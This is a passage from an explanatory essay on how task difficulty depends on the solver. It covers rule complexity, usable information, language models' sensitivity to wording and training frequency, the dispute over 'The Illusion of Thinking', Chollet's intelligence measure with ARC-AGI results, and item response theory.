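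Boolean complexity also depends on the language of the rules, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine. If the language includes "exactly one of", the rule for type II needs only two features and the rule for type VI only three, while type III still needs four. Type VI, which is the parity of three features and is easy to compute, would then be easier than type III. Feldman's choice of "and", "or" and "not" better matches what people find difficult, which is an empirical finding about people.

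Even among humans, the order of difficulty varies somewhat. In 2013 Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found that the advantage of type II depended partly on whether the instructions encouraged people to look for a rule. In 2004 J. David Smith and colleagues tested rhesus monkeys on the same six types and found that type II was no easier for them than types III to V.

### The task, the person or the pair

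Relational complexity depends on both the task and the person, because Halford and colleagues define it by "the least demanding strategy available to humans for that task". The task determines which variables interact and so can't be considered separately without losing information. The person's knowledge determines which variables they can treat as one and which strategies they can use. People also differ in how many variables they can relate at once, so a step that relates three variables can be too hard for a four-year-old but not for an adult.

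The resulting order of difficulty has to hold for a machine only if relating more variables is also what demands the most of its resources. Halford and colleagues describe one kind of neural network for which this is true. It represents the relation's name and each variable as a pattern over a group of units, and stores the relation using one further unit for every combination of one unit from each group. With ten units per group, a ternary relation takes 10,000 of these further units, a quaternary one 100,000 and one with five variables a million. Each added variable would therefore require more units than the last, whatever the subject matter. But in his commentary Tony Plate describes another kind of network, whose memory needs grow in proportion to the number of facts it stores. An ordinary program that keeps its facts in a list only has to make each entry slightly longer for each extra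 variable.

Some animals avoid the relational step. Pigeons that learn to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E will also choose B over D, a pair they have never seen. Clive Wynne showed in 1995 that simple learned preferences for individual items are enough to explain this, so the birds need not combine any premises. For such a solver, difficulty may depend on how much these preferences differ, but it does not depend on the number of related variables.

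Different tasks are also hard for people and computers. John Tsotsos showed in 1990 that some general forms of visual search are NP-complete, yet people see without noticeable effort. Adding 79 and 86 mentally is demanding for people but takes a computer almost no work. Halford and colleagues note that the human advantage in vision comes from a specialised system that people cannot deliberately redirect to other tasks.

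The scrambled height problems test this directly. A program that reads all the statements into memory before sorting the names does about the same work whether or not the statements are in order. A program that had to place each name immediately and then forget the statement would have trouble with the scrambled order too.

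## Difficulty that comes from a language model's training and input format

Scrambling the statements about height makes them harder for people to use, although the facts stay the same. Language models are also sensitive to the form of their input. They are trained on huge amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text, and some tasks are easier for them partly because similar text was more common in their training data.

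### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define how much an input helps a given class of models predict an answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability p receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits, which is zero if p is 1. For a class of models V,

usable information = lowest average penalty without the input − lowest average penalty with it,

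where each minimum is over all the models in V.

Suppose half of a shop's reviews are positive and half are negative, and a model has to predict whether each one is positive. Without reading the review, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 50%, for a penalty of 1 bit. If the best model in V gives the right answer a probability of 90% after reading each review, the penalty falls to 0.15 bits, so the usable information is 0.85 bits.

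Now suppose the shop encrypts the reviews with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. Shannon information ignores computing time, and a solver with unlimited time could decrypt the reviews, so their Shannon information about the answer is unchanged. If each review makes its verdict clear, this is the full 1 bit. But models that can only process ordinary language do no better than 50% on the encrypted reviews, so the usable information is close to zero. Decryption restores it, although no processing can increase Shannon information. If V contains every possible function, the two measures are equal, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's measure.

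The result depends entirely on which models V includes. If V includes a short program that has the secret key built in and decrypts the reviews quickly, the usable information is 1 bit again. The definition also assumes the best model in V, whether or not training would find it. A network large enough to compute a parity of ten bits can in principle use all the information in its input, even if gradient descent never finds the right weights.

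Researchers usually estimate the measure by training real models, so their estimates include failures of training. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, trained each model once with the inputs and once with blanks in their place. To score an instance, they divided the probability of its label with the input by the probability without it, then took the base-2 logarithm. The grammar dataset they used labels "Cynthia chewed" as ungrammatical. This sentence scored −3.51, which means that the label was about 11 times less probable with the input than without it. The label looks doubtful, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the apparently hardest instances were mislabelled.

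Instances' difficulty scores from four small language models had correlations above 0.80 between models on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on a grammar test. This is evidence for a partly shared order of difficulty, but only among models with similar designs and training. An instance's score also depends on the dataset it comes from. For example, "That was great!" may be easier to classify among restaurant reviews than among film reviews, even for the same class of models.

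### Common and rare versions of a task

A much weaker form of encryption moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Moving each letter of "gerr" back 13 places gives "tree", as does moving each letter of "fdqq" back 12. A program that decodes one can be made to decode the other by changing a single number. But people have long used shifts of 13 to hide spoilers and punchlines online, so text shifted by 13 is far more common in a language model's training data than text shifted by 12.

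In 2023 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet much more accurately than messages with rarer shifts. It also decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was likely, but only 13% when it was unlikely. Besides being more common, a shift of 13 has the advantage that moving the letters in the wrong direction gives the same result. That advantage can't explain why GPT-4 was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

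Reasoning models reduced these differences but did not remove them. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but was still more accurate and used fewer tokens on likely text. More recent models show a similar weakness with reasoning switched off. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which tested nine models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, concludes that they respond to how a problem looks instead of what it requires.

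### The same problem in different words

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) tested models on the same instances of three NP-hard problems in different wordings. One was graph colouring, which asks for the fewest colours needed so that no two connected points share a colour. In everyday wording, it became a question about how many parties to hold so that no former couple attends the same one. The knapsack problem became a lemonade stand with limited stock, and the travelling salesman problem became a seating plan for diplomats.

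They also inverted the rules of the textbook versions. In inverted colouring, for example, any two points without a connection must have different colours. They changed the data to match, so that the best colouring or route stayed the same and the best knapsack selection became the items left out of the original best selection. The table gives the percentage of 150 instances that each model solved optimally. The everyday figures are averages over three stories.

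| Problem | Wording | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | textbook | 61 | 100 |
| | everyday | 54 | 97 |
| | inverted | 1 | 38 |
| Knapsack | textbook | 48 | 63 |
| | everyday | 46 | 62 |
| | inverted | 51 | 67 |
| Travelling salesman | textbook | 31 | 35 |
| | everyday | 30 | 23 |
| | inverted | 17 | 28 |

Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that models still depend heavily on what they saw in training. The everyday stories test this more cleanly than inversion does, but most of them made little difference. Inversion had a large effect on colouring, but it also adds work. Suppose the text lists connections between points 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. In the ordinary version, the points in each listed pair must have different colours. In the inverted version, this rule applies to the unlisted pairs, so the model first has to work out that these are 1 and 3, 1 and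 4, and 2 and 4. As with the equivalent versions of the Tower of Hanoi, two problems with the same solution can require different steps.

Stronger evidence comes from a condition in which GPT-4o only had to translate the problem into code for an exact solver. GPT-4o solved 86% of the travelling salesman instances in textbook wording but 49% in everyday wording. For colouring, it solved 56% in textbook wording and 12% in everyday wording. Since the solver did the search, the everyday wording must have made the translation harder.

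The structure of the instance also affected accuracy. In a second set, Duchnowski and colleagues kept only instances that a simple greedy strategy fails to solve optimally, which for the knapsack problem means a Sahni-k of at least 1. On this set, GPT-4o's accuracy on textbook knapsack problems fell from 48% to 18% and R1's from 63% to 49%, which matches the pattern in people.

A newer model can miss problems that an older model in the same family solves. On the 149 puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because a model's answers can vary between runs.

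### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, started a public argument in June 2025 about what makes a puzzle hard for a reasoning model. It tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing. In the river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The models had to list every move.

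Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle. As they approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, even though most were well below their token limits. Giving them an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11.

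Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rarer on the web. They conclude that, without knowing a language model's training data, it is not easy to tell which of two problems is harder for it. This is a direct argument for solver-relative difficulty, but they did not examine the training data, and the puzzles also differ in other ways. The post *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticises the study for overlooking mundane explanations.

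In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objects that the number of moves measures how much work it takes to carry out a solution, not how hard it is to find one. The Tower of Hanoi needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs but no search. A solver can alternate between moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move with another disc. Another of the four puzzles, rearranging stacks of blocks, takes far fewer moves, but finding its shortest solution is NP-hard.

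Lawsen also found a serious error in the study, which had counted models as failing at river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three, although these puzzles have no solution. His other main objection was that, at about ten tokens per move, an output limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for at most 12 discs. Some models also stopped early, explaining that the list of moves would be too long. When he instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

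Any solver that has to list the moves for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi must write at least 32,767 of them. This minimum comes from the required form of the answer. A program that prints the moves needs only a few lines.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They replied that output limits could not explain the main result, because with ten discs the first error typically came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. They defended the ban on programs by saying that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

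*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication, partly supported each side. It asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at about eight discs, but it reliably solved river-crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take about 200 crossings. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three.

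The 100-pair puzzle is easy because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. This method doesn't work with a three-seat boat, and most tempting moves then break the rule. Ranking by number of moves therefore gives the wrong order of difficulty even within a single puzzle.

Failure with eight discs also does little to distinguish models from people. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which supports the Apple study, concedes that many people make mistakes at that size too.

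### Small errors over many steps

A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly as a puzzle gets longer, even if its ability stays the same. Suppose a model has a 99.73% chance of getting each move of the Tower of Hanoi right, regardless of its earlier moves. It will solve the puzzle 92% of the time with five discs, 50% with eight, and only 6% with ten.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake. This number is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. It is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. Two models with nearly equal accuracy per step can therefore differ greatly in how many steps they can complete without a mistake.

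Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving models a list of words with a number for each, then telling them which words' numbers to add. The models didn't need a plan or outside knowledge, but they still failed on long sums. Their accuracy per step also fell as they went on, partly because models that answered without written reasoning made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. A constant error rate doesn't explain this decline, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake in the Tower of Hanoi before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with ten.

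Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small internal errors build up over a task until they push the model to a wrong token. In the simplest form of their formula, with two independent directions for the errors, accuracy is

1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task and r depends on the model and the prompt. If a model is right 99% of the time at length 100, the formula gives 68% at length 200 and 25% at length 400. The general formula fitted most of their data from three models and eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, though it failed completely in one case. It supports a shared order of difficulty among instances of one repetitive task, because longer instances are harder for every model. How quickly accuracy falls, however, depends on the model and even on the wording of the prompt.

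If small errors are the problem, checking each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and chooses each one by a vote across repeated calls to a language model. It solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system can solve much larger puzzles than a single call to its model can, so the two count as different solvers.

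In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six somewhat newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again fell steeply beyond a level of complexity that depended on the puzzle, and gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. The leading companies have since released stronger models.

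### With and without written reasoning

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. Writing out intermediate results lets it use them in later steps, so a solver's budget includes the number of tokens it may write.

Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each model could complete in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps. R1, which DeepSeek built by training the same base model to reason, completed more than 100. Among other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Adding ten numbers may therefore be harder for a model that must answer at once than adding 1,000 is for a model that can write out its reasoning first.

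V3 and R1 differ in training as well as in budget, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without extended reasoning. In the Apple study, it did about as well without extended reasoning on the smallest puzzles, and sometimes better. Extended reasoning clearly helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on the largest ones the model failed either way. In its intermediate solutions for small puzzles, the model often found the right answer early and then explored wrong ones.

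More reasoning can also change the relative difficulty of tasks. Duchnowski and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on three problems in textbook wording, both in its reasoning mode and with that mode off, when they asked it to think step by step. With the mode off, its accuracy was similar on all three, at 35% for graph colouring, 29% for the knapsack problem and 27% for the travelling salesman problem. With the mode on, accuracy rose to 77% on graph colouring, stayed at 29% on knapsack and fell to 15% on travelling salesman. One possible reason for the drop is that the model ran out of tokens before it settled on an answer, as R1 did in 93 of 100 failed attempts that they examined.

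## Generalisation difficulty relative to prior knowledge and experience

A language model that has been trained on thousands of messages with each letter shifted by 13 places can decode another without learning anything new, so its success is poor evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar cipher. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that the same problem applies to skill in general, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a strong chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers.

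Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. A system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with fewer priors (the relevant knowledge it starts with) and less experience. Skill also counts for more on tasks with high generalisation difficulty, which is roughly the share of the solution that the system's training does not supply.

### The formal account

Chollet separates the system that learns from the fixed program it produces. A video game illustrates his terms:

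| Term | Meaning | In a video game |
|---|---|---|
| Task | a source of situations, a scoring rule, and a rule for how responses affect what comes next | the game |
| Situation and response | what the program receives and what it returns | a screen image and a button press |
| Feedback | full or partial information about the score | points on the screen |
| Intelligent system | whatever produces skill programs and revises itself after feedback | a training algorithm |
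| Skill program | a fixed program that turns situations into responses | the trained network |
| Curriculum | all the situations, responses and feedback in training | the practice games |
| Skill | a skill program's average total score in evaluation | the average score on new levels |
| Threshold | the skill that counts as solving the task | finishing nine levels in ten |
| Potential | the highest skill the system can reach on the task after the best curriculum | its best possible average score |
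| Scope | the tasks of some value that the system can learn to solve | the games it can master |

During training, the system revises itself after every response. In evaluation, its last skill program faces new situations alone.

Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in evaluation, and T the shortest one that gets the best possible score on the training situations. With K for Kolmogorov complexity,

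generalisation difficulty = K(S|T) / K(S).

The numerator is the number of bits needed to turn T into S. Chollet describes the ratio as the share of the solution that T explains, but the formula gives the share that T leaves unexplained. If T already reaches the threshold in evaluation, the ratio is zero.

The simplest rule that fits the training data can fail on new cases because it discards information. In Chollet's example, the training data are two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero". This rule fails on the next number, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. The longer program would have been wrong if the boundary had been zero.

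A second version of the formula takes account of what the system knows before training. Chollet calls it developer-aware, because a developer may have built in part of the answer:

developer-aware generalisation difficulty = K(S|T, initial system) / K(S).

Suppose the solution takes 100 bits, and 40 of them are still missing once T is available. The generalisation difficulty is 40/100, or 0.4. If a system's priors supply 30 of the missing bits, 10 remain, and the task's difficulty for that system is 0.1.

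Chollet measures priors and experience relative to K(S), the algorithmic complexity of the solution. Priors are the share of the solution that the initial system already contains, or (K(S) − K(S|initial system)) / K(S). Experience is the information about the solution, in bits, that each training step adds to what the system already has, summed over all steps and divided by K(S). Repeated information counts only if the system did not learn it earlier, so a slow learner accumulates more experience than a fast one from the same training.

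For each task, the system's intelligence score depends on

developer-aware generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Chollet multiplies generalisation difficulty, taken relative to prior knowledge and experience, by the threshold and by the value placed on the task. He then weights the result by the probability of each curriculum that leads to success and averages over the tasks in the scope.

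In the 100-bit example, suppose the training data contain the whole solution, although T keeps only 60 bits of it. Two systems absorb everything at once and reach the threshold. They differ only in that one starts with 30 relevant bits:

| | No relevant priors | 30 bits of priors |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Priors | 0 | 0.3 |
| Experience | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Ratio | 0.4 | 0.1 |

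The system with priors gets a quarter of the credit that the other system gets for the same skill. If the other system learned more slowly and had an experience of 1.5, its ratio would fall from 0.4 to about 0.27.

### What the ratio leaves out

The basic version of the formula depends on the curriculum, so it does not measure intrinsic difficulty, even though it has no term for the solver. A teacher who adds better examples can reduce a task's generalisation difficulty to zero without changing the situations in the evaluation.

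Chollet's definition also ignores the work of finding the solution. For the lamp that depends on ten of 100 switches, the shortest program that fits 100,000 examples is almost certainly the parity rule itself, which also gives the right answer for every new setting. The generalisation difficulty is therefore about zero, yet the network that Singhal and colleagues trained on that many examples did no better than chance on new ones. Chollet knows that his definition covers only information, and suggests that others could add computing time, energy or risk.

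Because the measure is a ratio, it also does not depend on the size of the solution. A task with 40 missing bits out of 100 scores the same as one with 400,000 missing bits out of a million.

### Comparing solvers with the same priors

The formula could in principle compare systems with different priors, since it subtracts credit for them. But Chollet thinks measuring priors fully is impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The systems should also be able to learn the same tasks, and the comparison should use a threshold that all of them can reach. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach it.

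The argument for matching solvers on prior knowledge is a good one for comparing how efficiently they learn. But someone who wants to know which system can do a job has no reason to exclude one that knew more at the start. The argument also doesn't show that the tasks are equally hard for solvers who haven't been matched, because it makes difficulty comparable by choosing solvers with similar prior knowledge.

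Chollet divides priors into reflexes, knowledge about the world, and assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that causes precede effects. He argues that a test should control for knowledge but not for ways of learning, because those are the intelligence it is meant to measure. His formula, however, conditions on the whole initial system, including its learning procedure, so a good learning procedure that shortens the path to the solution counts against the system as a prior. Chollet concedes that the line between knowledge and learning strategies is partly subjective.

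For the shared standard he chooses core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people are born with. It has four parts:

- **Objects:** things hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect one another by contact.
- **Agents:** some things pursue goals, and do so efficiently.
- **Number:** small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Space:** things have distances and directions, and can be inside or outside one another.

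Innate human knowledge does not include language, arrows, cats or chess, because people have to learn about them. Chollet expects the list of what is innate to be short, because evolution passes on little information, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. He therefore thinks humans share most of this knowledge with other primates.

### Objections and replies

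Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that the ratio depends heavily on the reference language. Suppose K(S|T) is 1 bit and K(S) is 100 bits, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every description is a million bits longer, the ratio is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

His language is extreme, but even a small change of language can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose one task has 40 missing bits out of 100 and another has 450 out of 1,000, so their difficulties are 0.4 and 0.45. If a different language adds 100 bits to every description, the difficulties become 140/200 and 550/1,100, or 0.7 and 0.5. Adding the same constant to ordinary description lengths would not change their order.

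Gurevich accepts that one could fix a language with little built-in information, but no algorithm can estimate K to within a fixed error for every string. He concludes that Chollet's approach is inspired by the mathematics but does not really rest on it.

Chollet largely avoids this objection because he does not present his definition as the only correct one and wants it to guide research, perhaps through a computable approximation. His own test limits priors and experience through the design of its tasks and never calculates the ratio. That is a reasonable use of a formula, but it leaves the numbers 0.4 and 0.1 as illustrations that nobody can check on a real task.

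Listing the priors is also a problem because, as Chollet admits, psychologists have not settled what people know at birth. He says the test should change as they learn more. Gurevich quotes Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, two psychologists who developed core knowledge theory, as suggesting a possible fifth system for social partners. If they are right, a task about who cooperates with whom would belong to core knowledge after all.

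The most important objection to intrinsic difficulty is that the standard is a particular solver. A task that assumes only core knowledge may be easy for a person and hard for an equally good learner with different innate assumptions. Chollet acknowledges this. He rejects placing all intelligences on one absolute scale, and argues that human tasks are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. He successfully defends the test this way, but gives up the claim that generalisation difficulty is intrinsic to the task.

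### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 definition. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. Rules include completing a symmetrical pattern, moving a red object until it touches a blue one, counting shapes and removing noise. Grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

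The design of ARC follows Chollet's definition of intelligence. Each of the 1,000 tasks is unique, so practice on some should help little with others, and each task has only a few examples, which limits the solver's experience. Chollet kept 200 tasks private so that developers could not build the answers into their systems.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which covers a yearly competition based on the tests, reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and between them solved every one. It also reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version with the same format, and at least two of them solved it. People can therefore solve all the tasks, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%.

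ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. It gives no instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games assume only core knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

### Results in late 2026

The best models now solve nearly everything in all three versions. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to 20 November 2026, with scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* for the organisation's standard set-up.

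| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best set-up | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The two ARC-AGI-3 columns differ in what the model retains. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model saves. The alternative preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that, with these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up.

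Memory can even change which version of ARC-AGI looks hardest. Most models in ARC Prize's table score far lower on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, gets 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2. But the six models with the highest ARC-AGI-3 scores all do better on it than on ARC-AGI-2. In the standard set-up, the three models in the table above go back to scoring lower on ARC-AGI-3. Percentages on different tests are only roughly comparable, but the order of difficulty here seems to depend on the solver, since a model with a different memory is a different solver.

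GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the competition for offline systems rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. ARC-AGI-2 became much easier for the best available systems within a year, although the knowledge its format assumes stayed the same.

### Do the tasks need little prior knowledge?

High scores by large models neither confirm nor refute the claim that core knowledge is enough, because a model may solve a task with knowledge that the task doesn't require. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. Its knowledge of logic and programming notation presumably came from training, and goes well beyond core knowledge. By Chollet's own rule, the test should not be used to compare such a model's intelligence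 with a person's.

The scores weaken the inference, often drawn from earlier failures, that a system must learn as efficiently as a person to do well on these tests. A system may instead do well because it knows enough to make the tasks less novel. *ARC Prize 2025* linked models' performance to how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and warned of new forms of contamination.

Astra's results reflect more than skill, however. On 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. Actions are a reasonable proxy for experience within a game, so the model did better than most people on the experience part of Chollet's ratio. Its priors are much larger than a person's, but nobody can say by how many relevant bits, so we cannot use the ratio to determine whether Astra or people learned more efficiently.

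Small systems provide better evidence about what the tasks require. According to ARC Prize, CompressARC trains a network on a single puzzle with no other data, and solves about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small transformer trained from scratch on only the puzzles, with the test answers hidden, scores 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports a larger network, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

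Another system has no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger gave a program hand-written detectors based on core knowledge and let it search for short rules that fit the examples. The program solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

A task that such a system solves does not require knowledge of language or the wider world. The systems still contain some knowledge from their designers. Vakde's network, for instance, receives information about each cell's position in the grid, which is elementary geometry. The systems' failures are harder to interpret, because a small network may have all the priors it needs and still fail for lack of computation or a good learning method.

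Human success doesn't show that core knowledge is enough for the remaining tasks either. The members of the public who solved ARC-AGI-2 tasks had no special training, but most had probably seen many diagrams, puzzles and computer games. Young children would be a better test, although they might fail for another reason, such as a smaller working memory.

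## Difficulty estimated from the results of many solvers

Chollet's measure requires a list of what a solver already knows, which psychologists cannot yet supply even for people. Test designers have an older method that doesn't need this list. They give the same questions to many solvers and estimate each question's difficulty from which solvers answer it correctly. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, points out that these estimates usually come from earlier results on the same population, not from a theory of what makes a problem hard.

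### The Rasch model

The share of solvers who fail a question is a crude measure of its difficulty, because it also depends on who tried the question. A question that half of a mathematics olympiad team gets wrong is harder than one that half of a primary-school class gets wrong. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that correct for this by estimating the difficulty of each question, or item, together with the ability of each solver.

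The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. If a solver has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, then

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. Here are two solvers and two items that fit the model:

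| Solver | Ability | Item X (difficulty 0) | Item Y (difficulty 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Strong | 2.2 | 90% | 75% |

The weak solver succeeds on 50% of attempts at item X and 25% of attempts at item Y, a gap of 25 percentage points. The strong solver succeeds on 90% and 75%, a gap of 15 points. But for both solvers, the odds of success are three times as high on X as on Y (1:1 against 1:3 for the weak solver, and 9:1 against 3:1 for the strong one).

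Under the Rasch model, two items can be compared without knowing anyone's ability, by counting the solvers who get exactly one of them right. Suppose a weak solver has a 50% chance of getting item X right and a 25% chance of getting item Y right, while a strong solver's chances are 90% and 75%. The weak solver gets only X right with a probability of 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, and only Y with a probability of 12.5%. For the strong solver, the figures are 22.5% and 7.5%. The ratio is three to one in both cases, and its natural logarithm, about 1.1, is the difference in difficulty. If the model holds, comparisons between items do not depend on which solvers were in the sample. Rasch called this property specific objectivity, and defenders of the model prize it.

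Difficulty is then intrinsic relative to a population, a middle position between the intrinsic and solver-relative notions. For all solvers who fit the model with the same item difficulties, the items have the same ranking and the same distances between them. Other solvers may not fit, and this can be checked only against their results. The data also determine only the differences among abilities and difficulties, since adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction.

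Under a more flexible model, such as the two-parameter model, solvers can differ in how they rank some items by difficulty, even if the model fits their results perfectly. The two-parameter model gives each item a slope as well as a difficulty, because success rises more steeply with ability on some items than on others. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and slope 2, and another has difficulty 1 and slope 0.5. A solver of ability 2 succeeds on the first 98% of the time and on the second 62%, so the first item is easier for that solver. A solver of ability −2 succeeds on the first 2% of the time and on the second 18%, so the second item is easier.

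### When populations rank items differently

Suppose 90% of people and 30% of AI models solve item A, while 40% of people and 80% of models solve item B. The success rates in a mixed pool then depend on its composition:

| Pool | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% people, 10% models | 84% | 44% |
| 50% people, 50% models | 60% | 60% |
| 10% people, 90% models | 36% | 76% |

Task B looks harder in the first pool, and task A looks harder in the last. They tie in the evenly mixed pool, although neither population finds them equally hard. Testing more solvers in the same proportions only gives a more precise estimate of difficulty for that mixture.

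Test designers use differential item functioning analysis to find items that are harder for solvers from one group than for equally able solvers from another. They usually judge ability by scores on the rest of the test. A word problem about cricket, for example, may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who have.

One group may have a lower success rate on a task because it is weaker overall, so a lower rate alone does not show that the task's difficulty differs between groups. People's odds of success are 13.5 times as high on A as on B. If models had solved A 50% of the time and B 7% of the time, their odds would have had about the same ratio, and lower ability would have explained their results. But models' odds are 9.3 times as high on B as on A. Assuming that solvers within each group have similar abilities, no single pair of difficulties for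 A and B fits both groups.

One cannot tell from these figures whether A is unusually hard for models or B is unusually easy for them. Analysts usually settle this by assuming that most of the other items work the same way for both groups. That assumption is reasonable for pupils from two neighbouring schools but doubtful for people and language models.

### How much the choice of solvers matters

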